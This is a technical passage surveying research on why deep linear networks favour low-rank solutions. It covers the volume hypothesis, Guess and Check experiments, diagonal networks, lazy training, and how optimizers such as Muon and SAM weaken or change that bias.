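A product of layers can have a low effective rank at depths where it is still far from rank one. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) argues heuristically that the effective rank is approximately the width divided by the number of hidden layers. A direct calculation for $N$ square layers of large width $k$ gives a similar result. It uses another smooth measure of effective rank, $(\sum_r \sigma_r^2)^2 / \sum_r \sigma_r^4$, which is about $k/(N+1)$.

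By that count, a random product of four layers of width 100 has about 20 directions, and its two largest singular values are close together. So random weights alone do not explain the much lower effective rank that Arora and colleagues found in trained networks of this width with two to four layers.

Most of these results assume Gaussian entries. Hanin and Paouris conjecture that other well-behaved distributions give similar results. According to *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices* (2025), Hanin and Jiang have since proved such a result for the overall distribution of the singular values.

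### Guess and Check in wide networks

A preference among random weights matters for learning only if it remains among the weights that fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, it does, because among those weights, the ones that also do well on new data take up far more volume than the ones that do not. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would generalize. Guess and Check tests this directly by drawing random weights until a draw fits.

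Alexander and colleagues prove that the hypothesis fails in wide linear networks. In a two-layer network, each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden units, and two entries in the same row share the second layer's weights. With one hidden unit, a large known entry makes it likely that the shared weight is large, and therefore that the missing entry is too. With many hidden units, the sum of the squared shared weights hardly varies from draw to draw, so a known entry contains almost no information about it. For Gaussian weights, the correlation between the squares of the two entries is $1/(k+3)$, which is 0.25 at width 1 and less than 0.01 at width 100.

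In the limit of infinite width, all entries of the product are independent Gaussian variables. The network then has the same prior as a single layer, and the known entries contain no information about the missing ones. The theorem covers more general measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. With Gaussian weights,

$$P(\text{low test error} \mid \text{fit}) - P(\text{low test error}) = O\big(1/\sqrt{k}\big).$$

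In a very wide network, then, Guess and Check does no better than a single random draw that is not checked against the data. This holds for any fixed depth, and also for networks with certain nonlinear activation functions, such as tanh. In the limit of infinite width, the weights need not be Gaussian.

Gradient descent does much better in some of these cases. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about two-layer linear networks that start from very small Gaussian weights. If the measurements are good enough, gradient descent comes close to the hidden low-rank matrix, with a probability that tends to one as the network gets wider. The successful solutions exist in the wide network, but they take up so little volume that random draws almost never find them.

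### Guess and Check in deep networks

Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues concerns a hidden matrix with rank one and norm 1. The prior draws Gaussian weights, then rescales the layers so that their product also has norm 1. Among draws that fit the training data, at most a fraction of order $1/N$ have a test error above a constant multiple of the training tolerance.

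The proof first sets aside the first and last layers. The results of Hanin and Paouris imply that the product of the remaining square layers is close to rank one, except with a probability that falls exponentially with depth. Including the first and last layers weakens the bound on this probability to order $1/N$.

The theorem also assumes a restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so if both matrices give nearly the same measurements, they must be nearly equal. A draw that is close to rank one and fits the data must therefore be close to the hidden matrix.

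The rescaling to norm 1 also does some of the work. Take a two-by-two table with ½ on its diagonal and two gaps $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the whole table has Frobenius norm 1. Then $a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac12$, so the possible completions form a circle. A single normalized layer that fits the diagonal is equally likely to end up anywhere on it. In a deep network of width 2, the draws that fit are also close to rank one, which requires $ab = \tfrac14$. Only two points on the circle satisfy this: $a = b = \tfrac12$ and $a = b = -\tfrac12$. If the prior did not already contain the right norm, rank one would leave infinitely many completions. (The remaining tie arises because the two diagonal entries don't satisfy the isometry property.)

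The constant in the bound depends on the width, as expected from the Lyapunov exponents, so a fixed number of layers cannot produce the same preference at every width.

### Small matrices, a billion draws

Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5-by-5 matrices, which are small enough for Guess and Check to be practical. The hidden matrix had rank one and norm 1, and the training data were 15 random measurements of it. A rank-one matrix of this size has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can be enough to recover it. The researchers ran eight trials per setting, each with 100 million draws when they varied the width and a billion when they varied the depth.

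At depth 2, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than a random draw. At width 5, its results approached those of gradient descent as depth rose from 2 to 10. This agrees with the table of exponents. At width 5, a tenfold change in the ratio takes about 16 layers, so ten layers should produce a clear preference that is still far from complete. Gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth in the linear networks.

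The depth theorem requires the rescaling and the width theorem excludes it, so the two use different priors and do not describe the same network as it grows wider or deeper. Alexander and colleagues list this among the limitations, but they also ran the depth experiment without rescaling and found that Guess and Check still improved. They saw the same pattern with uniformly distributed weights and in matrix completion.

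When the hidden matrix had rank two and there were 22 measurements, Guess and Check again improved with depth. But gradient descent did worse in the deeper networks, where its solutions had a lower effective rank than the hidden matrix.

The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so they guarantee nothing until the network reaches some unknown width or depth. The theorem about depth covers only linear networks and hidden matrices of rank one. The theorem about width fixes the training tolerance in advance, so it leaves open whether a strict enough tolerance would make Guess and Check generalize at any given width.

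### Volume near an exact fit

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, studies what happens as the tolerance shrinks. It keeps the network fixed and asks how quickly the volume of weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ disappears as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. A comment on the forum post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes much of the theory as an asymptotic analysis of this volume, which behaves like

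$$V(\epsilon) \approx C\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \,(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means more of the volume lies close to an exact fit. Miki Aoyagi has worked out learning coefficients for linear networks, but for a fully known two-by-two table, counting conditions is enough to find them.

In a single layer, each of the four entries must be within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of its target, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^2$ and $\lambda$ is 2 for every table. Two layers of width 2 can produce the zero matrix under three conditions instead of four: both layers have rank one, and the second layer maps the first layer's only output direction to zero. Each condition contributes a factor of $\sqrt\epsilon$ to the volume, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.5.

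For a rank-one table, $\lambda$ stays at 2, but the logarithm in the formula now matters. In the table with 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, three entries still impose ordinary conditions. Near the point where both layers equal this table, the fourth entry is essentially a product of two small weights, $xy$. The region where $|xy| < \sqrt\epsilon$ is larger than the region where a single weight is that small, by a factor that grows like $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. With $N$ layers, the fourth entry is a product of $N$ small weights and the factor grows like $(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{N-1}$, while a rank-two table gets no such factor.

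At width 2, the prior gives more volume to the region near a rank-one table than to the region near a rank-two table, and more so with every added layer. At width 3, the fourth entry is a sum of two or more products, which is close to zero less often, and the logarithmic factor disappears. Depth can then favour rank one only through the constant $C$, and the learning coefficient gives no information about $C$.

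### Networks with a single output

Depth can also change the prior without favouring simpler functions. Hanin and Zlokapa solve the case of a linear network with one output, Gaussian weights and an exact fit to the training data. Requiring an exact fit is the limit of Guess and Check as the tolerance goes to zero. The product matrix is then a single row $\theta$, so the prior cannot favour one rank over another. At every depth, the prior assigns the same probability density to all rows of the same length, so it doesn't favour any direction of $\theta$ either.

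The training examples fix the part of $\theta$ that lies along the training inputs. The remaining part points in a completely random direction, whatever the depth. Depth affects only what we can infer from the data about size. In a network with hidden layers, the prior covers a wide range of overall sizes, so the length of the fixed part indicates the overall size and therefore the likely length of the remaining part.

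For wide networks with fixed, data-independent priors, the strength of this effect depends on a single number:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}} = \frac{\text{depth} \times \text{number of training examples}}{\text{width}} .$$

As depth grows, the average squared weight in the directions that the data leave open approaches the average in the directions that the data fix. In that limit, the network makes the same predictions as a shallow network whose prior variance was chosen to suit the data. Hanin and Zlokapa call this optimal extrapolation, judged by Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the training data. If the width is proportional to the number of training examples, the evidence is greatest when the depth is also proportional to the width. Their case for depth therefore rests on an adjustable scale, not on low rank.

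### The volume hypothesis beyond linear networks

Before these theorems, Huh and colleagues had conjectured that low-rank embeddings take up a greater share of the weight space in deeper networks, and that deeper networks are therefore more likely to learn them. An embedding is the set of features a network computes just before its last layer. Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random networks with 32 by 32 layers and compared the features of 256 random inputs. The effective rank fell steadily as the depth rose from 1 to 16, both in linear networks and in networks with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The table of exponents gives 140 layers for a tenfold separation at this width, so 16 layers should lower the rank gradually without bringing it close to one.

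Deeper networks also ended with a lower effective rank after training to zero error. Huh and colleagues found this bias toward low rank in linear networks with optimizers as different as Adam, evolutionary search and random search. They conclude that it comes from how the layers are arranged, not from gradient descent.

However, the second half of the conjecture does not follow from the first. The share of weight space that a solution occupies determines how likely Guess and Check is to find it, but gradient descent can reach regions that random draws almost never hit, as it does in wide linear networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and see their explanation as complementing those based on gradient descent.

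Experiments on image classifiers have produced conflicting results. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) report that Guess and Check and other gradient-free methods were about as accurate as stochastic gradient descent with few training examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace this result to the starting weights, which Chiang et al. drew uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large scores, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training stops early. This does not affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the scores but not the predicted class.

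Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent classified 83.6% of new images correctly and Guess and Check classified 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same. Gradient descent also improved almost all the networks it started from that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the training images.

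Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Extra width helped gradient descent but not Guess and Check, which broadly agrees with the linear theory. Extra depth made Guess and Check worse, the reverse of what Alexander and colleagues found. Differences between the two settings could explain this. Adding layers to a nonlinear network lets it represent new functions, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it also made random weights less likely to fit the training data. In the linear theorem, the target is a rank-one matrix of known norm, and the product of many random matrices resembles such a matrix. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since they could use at most 32 training images.

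The amount of data may explain part of the conflict. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) study networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. They use a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, to estimate volumes far too small for Guess and Check to find. For their basic network on handwritten digits, a typical network that fit 30 training images perfectly classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 training images, the gap narrowed to 75.0% versus 88.5%.

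The gap narrowed in most of their comparisons but never closed. With 600 training images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points across three architectures and two datasets. Adding a layer had no consistent effect on the accuracy of the typical fit. On the digits, it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.5% with 300 training images and lowered it from 75.0% to 72.9% with 600.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the hypothesis more support. It finds that solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data occupy much smaller volumes, which could explain why ordinary training never reaches them. But Pakman and colleagues point out that volume cannot be the basic explanation, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the function to be learned.

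## Settings in which the bias weakens or disappears

Extra layers lowered the rank of the solution in networks that had many outputs, were trained on tables with missing entries, started with weights near zero and used plain gradient descent. If one of these conditions changes, the effect of depth can shrink or vanish. Depth may then favour another kind of simplicity, such as using few inputs, or it may only change how easily training reaches a solution that a shallower network would also find.

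### When the data give every output

If a linear network has one output, its product matrix has one row, so every nonzero solution has rank one and a preference for low rank cannot distinguish between them. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 1. The rows (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) all fit it. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that as the starting weights of a fully connected network approach zero, the row it learns approaches the fitting row with the smallest Euclidean norm, which here is (0.2, 0.4). The result holds at every depth, provided training brings the loss to zero. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, derive it for two layers by a different method.

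Depth makes no difference here because the first layer's gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so training can move its rows only in directions spanned by those inputs. Any part of the layers' product that is perpendicular to the inputs comes from the starting weights and shrinks to zero as they do. In that limit, the product is a single row that combines the training inputs, and only one such combination fits the data, so a single layer trained from zero reaches the same solution.

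This argument holds for any number of outputs. Suppose a network has many outputs and every training example specifies all of them, as in ordinary regression. Let $P$ be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. All exact solutions $W$ agree on the training inputs, so they all have the same $WP$, and training from vanishing weights ends at this matrix whatever the depth. Multiplying by a projection cannot increase any singular value, so $WP$ has the lowest rank, the smallest nuclear norm and the smallest Frobenius norm of all exact solutions. Since training a single layer already reaches this solution, extra layers can change only the order in which training learns its directions.

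Matrix completion is different because each column of the table is a training example with some of its outputs missing. Different solutions can then be simplest by different measures, and depth can affect which measure training favours. With squared error and vanishing starting weights, depth cannot lower the rank of the final matrix unless some examples are missing some of their outputs.

For two-class problems with one output, Yun and colleagues give a new proof of a result by Ji and Telgarsky. Once a fully connected linear network classifies the training data correctly, further training turns the single row of its end-to-end matrix towards the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. This direction is again the same at every depth, including for a single layer.

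*Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Uhler, 2020) studies networks whose layers are aligned, meaning that the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next. It proves that if the singular values of every layer start below 1, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm as the number of layers goes to infinity. Training never changes the part of the product of the layers' weight matrices that the data leave undetermined. That part is a product of numbers below 1, so each added layer makes it smaller. Depth helps here only by bringing the starting product closer to zero, and a single layer that started at zero would end at the same solution.

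### Diagonal networks

In a diagonal network, every weight matrix is diagonal, so each input has its own chain of weights and the chains meet only at the output. An input's coefficient is the product of the weights in its chain. By the growth law, stronger chains grow faster, and the inputs compete as directions do in a fully connected network. Training therefore favours sparse solutions, which use few inputs.

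Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work out this preference exactly. They give each input two chains with opposite signs, so that the output is zero at the start although the weights are not. If all weights start at $\alpha$, a two-layer network ends at the fitting coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_j q\!\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(z/2).$$

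For small $z$, $q$ grows like $z^2$, and for large $z$ it grows like $|z|\ln|z|$. A large initialization therefore leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. As the initialization shrinks to zero, the result approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse.

In the example with inputs 1 and 2 and output 1, the sparse solution is (0, 0.5). Solving the equations for this network at several depths gives the coefficient of the first input, which would be zero if the network used only the second:

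| Depth $N$ | $\alpha^N = 1$ | $\alpha^N = 10^{-3}$ | $\alpha^N = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.022 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 0.000007 |

A single layer never becomes sparse. With two layers, the unwanted coefficient shrinks in proportion to the square root of the starting size, and with three layers it shrinks in proportion to the starting size. The difference is greater when the inputs are nearly equal. If they are 0.9 and 1, shrinking the coefficient on the 0.9 input to 0.01 requires a starting size of about $10^{-20}$ at depth 2 and about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at depth 3.

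According to Woodworth and colleagues, adding layers hastens the transition to sparse solutions. At depth 2, the starting weights may have to be exponentially small to reach a sparse solution, whereas moderately large ones are enough to come close to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. They suggest this is one reason researchers have found it hard to demonstrate the limit of small starting weights in matrix factorization experiments. Which solution a network reaches can determine whether it generalizes. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, the sparse solution needs on the order of $r \ln d$ examples to do well on new data, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of $d$.

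When all weights start equal, adding layers does not change the limit. At depth 10, as at depth 2, it is the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, whereas weight decay would favour the smallest sum of the powers $|\beta_j|^{2/N}$. In classification, Yun and colleagues do find a limit that involves the sum of these powers, though it need only satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum. Training also approaches this limit slowly. In their simulations with two-layer networks, the coefficients still clearly depended on the starting weights after two million steps, when the loss was already near 0.00001.

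If the weights start unequal, extra layers also make the outcome less predictable. Let $\eta_j$ be the relative size of the starting weights in the chain of input $j$. For regression, Yun and colleagues show that a vanishing start leads to the solution with the smallest

$$\sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{\eta_j^{\,N-2}} .$$

Suppose the last layer starts at zero and the other layers all start with the same weights as each other. At depth 2, the exponent on the relative sizes of the starting weights is zero, so those sizes have no effect in the limit. At depth 3, if the first input's weights start more than twice as large as the second's, the example network ends at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5). At depth 10, they only need to start 9% larger. Both solutions use only one input, but the starting weights determine which one.

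The starting size of a diagonal network also depends on more than the product of its weights. Azulay and colleagues find that in two-layer networks, the sum of the squared weights takes the place of $\alpha^2$ in the formula. A chain with weights 0.1 and 0.1 has the same product as one with weights 1 and 0.01, but its sum of squares is about 50 times smaller, so it leads to a much sparser solution. Two experiments with the same depth and the same starting products can therefore reach different results.

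### Commuting measurements

Arora and colleagues proved that deeper networks can also end at the smallest nuclear norm, but only under special conditions. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the table's entries, and its weights must form a symmetric matrix. These matrices must commute, meaning that any two of them give the same product in either order. Every layer must start as the same multiple of the identity matrix. The result applies to the limit of the trained solutions as this starting multiple shrinks to zero, and it assumes that the limit exists and fits the data.

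Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If training starts from a multiple of the identity, the product matrix keeps these eigenvectors throughout, because the starting point scales them all equally and no measurement mixes them. Only the eigenvalues of the product matrix change, and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. The problem is then equivalent to training a diagonal network, and Yun and colleagues derive the theorem as a special case of their results. The eigenvalues cannot become negative in this setting, so their sum is the nuclear norm.

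Adding a second layer can still matter. Suppose the only measurement of a two-by-two matrix is that its top-left entry plus twice its bottom-right entry equals 1. A single layer that starts from zero ends with eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.4, so the matrix has rank two. Networks with two or more layers approach eigenvalues 0 and 0.5, which gives rank one, and a third layer only reduces the need for a very small start. In the table with ones on its diagonal, by contrast, each known entry fixes one eigenvalue, so this start led to the identity at every depth.

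Few practical problems meet these conditions. In a symmetric table, knowing one diagonal entry and one off-diagonal entry in the same row is enough to give measurements that do not commute. The special starting weights also matter, because deep networks that started from random weights reached low-rank solutions even on the diagonal tables.

Bernstein and Uhler derive a similar condition by asking when gradient descent with finite steps can keep the layers of a network with several outputs aligned. With three or more square layers and squared error, this is possible in regression only if a single set of directions diagonalizes both the inputs' correlations and their correlations with the outputs. For measurements of a matrix, all the measurement matrices must share their input and output directions. Gradient flow preserves balance between the layers exactly, but a step of finite size $\eta$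 changes the difference between neighbouring layers by an amount of order $\eta^2$. In ordinary training the growth law is therefore an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller. Simulations with random weights and finite steps still show the same order of learning.

### Large starting weights

In the earlier example with target strengths 2 and 1, both directions started at 0.001, and extra layers held the weak one back. If both start at 0.5 instead, then when the strong direction reaches 1, the weak one is at 0.67, 0.63 and 0.62 in networks of depth 1, 2 and 3, so depth makes almost no difference. The two strengths start equal and stay within a factor of two of each other until then, so the growth law has little difference to amplify.

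With much larger starting weights, training enters the lazy regime, which Woodworth and colleagues call the kernel regime. Suppose every weight in a chain starts at 10 and their product has to change by 1. In a two-layer chain, each weight moves by about 0.05, or 0.5%. In a three-layer chain, each moves by about 0.003, or 0.03%. The weights change so little that the gradient of the output with respect to each weight stays nearly constant, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Training then ends at the function that fits the data and is closest to the starting function, under a distance measure set by the starting weights.

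Large initial weights can remove the benefit of depth in matrix completion entirely. If every layer starts as a large multiple of the identity, a small change to one entry of a layer changes almost only the same entry of the product. Training on the known entries then leaves the missing ones nearly unchanged, much as it would with a single layer. Both the order of learning and the preference for a low-rank final matrix disappear. The same can happen to a network that started with small weights but has already trained on other data, as when a new entry of the two-by-two table was added after training on the diagonal.

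Chizat and colleagues show that lazy training appears at any width in a broad class of models, not only linear networks, when the starting scale goes to infinity. Woodworth and colleagues build on this work.

### Width and the scaling of the output

Width can also make training lazy, even when the network's starting function is close to zero. In a two-layer network, each entry of the product matrix is the inner product of a row of the second layer and a column of the first. Suppose both vectors have squared length $R^2$ and are nearly perpendicular at the start. Changing their inner product by 1 requires each vector to change by about $1/(2R^2)$ of its length.

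With $k$ hidden units and weights of standard deviation $s$, $R^2$ is about $ks^2$ and the entries of the product start at about $\sqrt{k}\,s^2$. At width 10,000 and $s = 0.032$, the entries start at around 0.1 but $R^2$ is about 10, so the vectors change by only 5%. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues on 100-by-100 matrices, with width 100 and $s = 0.001$, $R^2$ was 0.0001 and the vectors had to grow many times larger. Woodworth and colleagues show more generally that matrix factorization can become lazy as width grows, even if the starting scale shrinks to zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Large width also removed the preference for low rank among untrained weights, but for a different reason.

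Whether wide networks are lazy depends on the parameterization, which includes how the output scales with width. In a two-layer network whose weights have standard deviation 1, one can divide the sum over hidden units by $\sqrt{k}$ or by $k$. Dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ gives the neural tangent parameterization, in which the vectors have to change by about 5% at width 100 and 0.5% at width 10,000 to change an output by 1. Dividing by $k$ gives the mean-field parameterization, in which they have to change by about 50% at every width, because the smaller factor in front of the sum reduces the effect of each weight change on the output.

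*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) extends this comparison to deep networks with random starting weights and random data. It derives equations for the training and test loss when the width, number of inputs and number of examples are all large and in fixed proportion. Under the neural tangent parameterization, the hidden layers change less as width grows, and the network approaches a model that is linear in its weights. Wider networks can then train more slowly, and the best learning rate rises with width. Under the mean-field parameterization, the hidden layers keep changing at any width, wider networks train faster, and the best learning rate stays about the same.

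The main model has a single output, so it cannot be used to test for a preference for low rank. It does establish whether the layers change enough for such a preference to be possible. Whether wide networks are lazy therefore depends on how they are scaled, and a claim about how training behaves in very large networks has to specify the parameterization.

### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, removes the advantage that strong directions have under gradient descent. It sets all the nonzero singular values of each layer's matrix of proposed changes to about 1, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones.

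Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version, Spectral GD, which sets the singular values to exactly 1 and leaves out momentum. They credit the central result to Vasudeva and colleagues. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, each layer's factor in a direction grows at speed 1 until the direction reaches its target, so

$$\sigma_r(t) = \min(t^2,\ \text{target}_r) .$$

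For the targets 2 and 1, both directions reach strength 1 at time 1, which completes the weak direction. The strong one finishes at time 1.41. The effective rank at time 1 is 2.00, above the target's 1.89. In the two-layer network under gradient flow, it was only 1.19 when the strong direction reached 1. There are no plateaus between ranks. With $N$ layers, every direction grows as $t^N$ instead of $t^2$, so extra depth does not separate the directions either.

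The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that share the target's directions. For gradient flow, the second assumption is reasonable if the starting weights are small, because they turn towards the target's directions early in training. Dragutinović and colleagues note that Spectral GD does not produce this early alignment in linear attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in language models. In their simulations without assuming alignment, all parts of the model still grew together.

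Both optimizers eventually reach the same matrix when the target is fully known. To test whether they differ when data are missing, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network on a task with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed vector. Each source and destination has its own layer, but all share a 64-by-64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs, so the task is matrix completion with whole blocks missing rather than single entries.

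Both optimizers fitted the training pairs perfectly. With stochastic gradient descent, the network gave the right answers for the 35 held-out pairs, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, as the task requires. With Spectral GD, the network failed on the held-out pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Under gradient descent, a representation that many pairs share receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than separate solutions for each pair. Spectral GD removes that advantage by equalizing the singular values. In this task, switching optimizers removed the preference for a low-rank final solution as well as the order of learning.

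Two small nonlinear experiments with the full Muon optimizer had similar results. In one, a transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it handled the new step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2. After training with Muon, it did poorly on the new step.

The other experiment added a bright pixel to handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the label. When digit and pixel later disagreed, the network trained with gradient descent mostly classified images by the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. But gradient descent learns the dominant feature first, which helps only if that feature is the right one. When the pixel was bright enough to become the dominant feature, the network trained with Muon did better.

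Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain stochastic gradient descent because it is unstable. Other optimizers may preserve more of the bias. For instance, Adam did not remove the difference between two and three layers in matrix completion.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Minor First, Major Last* compares SAM with gradient descent on two-class problems. With one layer, both converge to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. In a two-layer diagonal network, SAM can reverse the order in which the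 network learns features.

Suppose that there is one training example, with inputs of sizes $\mu_1 < \mu_2 < \dots$, and that all weights start equal. Apart from a common factor, the coefficient of input $j$ grows at the rate

$$2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ increases with the size of the weights. Without $\rho$, this is gradient flow, and the largest input always grows fastest. With it, the term in brackets penalizes large inputs, most of all while the weights are small. For inputs of 1 and 2 and $n = 1.5\rho$, the coefficient of the smaller input grows at rate 0.67 while that of the larger one shrinks at rate 1.33. If the weights keep growing, the advantage passes to larger and larger inputs. If the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle on a direction, they end at the same sparse solution that gradient descent would reach.

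With SAM, however, the loss may not go to zero. If the starting weights are below a threshold, all coefficients shrink towards zero and the network learns nothing. Small starting weights above the threshold still delay the learning of the dominant input. Gradient flow, by contrast, needs small starting weights to favour sparse solutions.

A second variant of SAM shifts every weight by the same amount $\rho$, and here even the final solution can change. An input whose weights start below $\rho$ drops out of the competition. Among the others, the winner in a network of depth $N$ is the input with the largest

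$$\mu_j(\alpha_j - \rho)^{N-2},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the starting size of its weights. Take inputs of 1 and 2 whose weights start at 0.2 and 0.14 in a three-layer network. Gradient flow, with $\rho = 0$, selects the larger input, because 0.28 exceeds 0.2. With $\rho = 0.1$ the values are 0.1 and 0.08, so the smaller input wins. The paper derives these results for a single example, and its simulations with several examples gave the same pattern. In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the standard variant of SAM put relatively more emphasis on background pixels than gradient descent did.

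### What remains of the bias in each setting

The table lists the settings in turn, with the form of bias that each one affects.

| Setting | Form of bias | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One output, or all outputs of every example known | Depth does not lower the rank of the final solution | The smallest-norm solution at every depth; with several outputs, strong directions still come first |
| Diagonal network, equal small starting weights | Sparsity takes the place of low rank | The same sparse limit from depth 2 on, which deeper networks approach from less extreme starts |
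| Diagonal network of depth 3 or more, unequal starting weights | Sparsity | A sparse solution, but the starting weights influence which one |
| Commuting measurements, start at a small multiple of the identity | No further preference for low rank beyond depth 2 | The smallest nuclear norm at every depth from 2 on |
| Large starting weights | Both the order of learning and the low-rank final solution fade | A solution close to the starting function |
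| Very wide network, neural tangent parameterization | As with large starting weights | Nearly fixed features |
| Very wide network, mean-field parameterization | Width alone does not remove the bias | Layers that change at every width |
| Spectral GD (simplified Muon) | No strongest-first order; no low-rank final solution in the task with missing blocks | An exact fit, with all directions growing together |
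| Standard SAM, two-layer diagonal network | Weak inputs can come first | The sparse limit, if the loss goes to zero |

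## Whether the results carry over to nonlinear networks

A network with a nonlinear function between its layers has no product matrix, so there is no single set of singular values to follow. Rank can refer to each layer's weights, to the features just before the last layer, or to the function as a whole, and these ranks can differ. The tendency to learn simple parts first carries over best, while the preference for low-rank solutions carries over only in some settings. Low rank in a nonlinear network is also only weak evidence that a short program could compute the same function.

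### Learning simple parts first

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) treats hidden-layer neurons, convolutional filters and attention heads all as units. Two units with the same weights receive the same gradient, so they stay identical under gradient flow. A wide network with duplicate units therefore behaves like a narrower one. Each point where the narrower network would stop training corresponds to a point where the wide one has zero gradient, usually a saddle. Training can move from a solution that needs one unit to a solution that needs two, and so on.

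"Simple" here means expressible with few units, which translates to low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few filters in a convolutional network and few heads in an attention model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles exist in deep networks too, but analyse how training moves between them only for two-layer networks.

Similar-looking plateaus can have different causes. A two-layer linear network learns in stages because it learns strong directions in the data faster. Linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax step of ordinary attention, learns in stages because its units start at different random values. The simplest growth of this kind follows $dv/dt = v^2$. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second is still at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. If growth were proportional to size, the second would be at 0.8. Adding heads shortens the plateaus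 because the largest starting values are then closer together, whereas extra width has little effect in a linear network. If all directions of the target are equally strong, a linear network learns them together, but linear self-attention still learns in stages.

The pattern probably does not hold for tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights first line up along one direction. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so the units' weights do not stay proportional to each other as they grow, and training does not guide the network towards the one-unit saddle.

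For deep ReLU networks, the proven results concern how training escapes the saddle at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that along the fastest escape route, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor that grows like $\ell^{1/4}$. This growth is slow. Ignoring constants, the factor is 2 in layer 16 and reaches 10 only in layer 10,000. The first layers can have a higher rank, and the paper gives a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two and all later layers have rank one. The paper conjectures that training then visits further saddles of increasing rank.

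Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at scale one, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when $r = 2$ and to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r \ge 3$. These are the same laws as in deep linear networks, except that the number of small layers replaces the depth. A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore stays on the plateau about as long as a two-layer network, apart from a constant factor.

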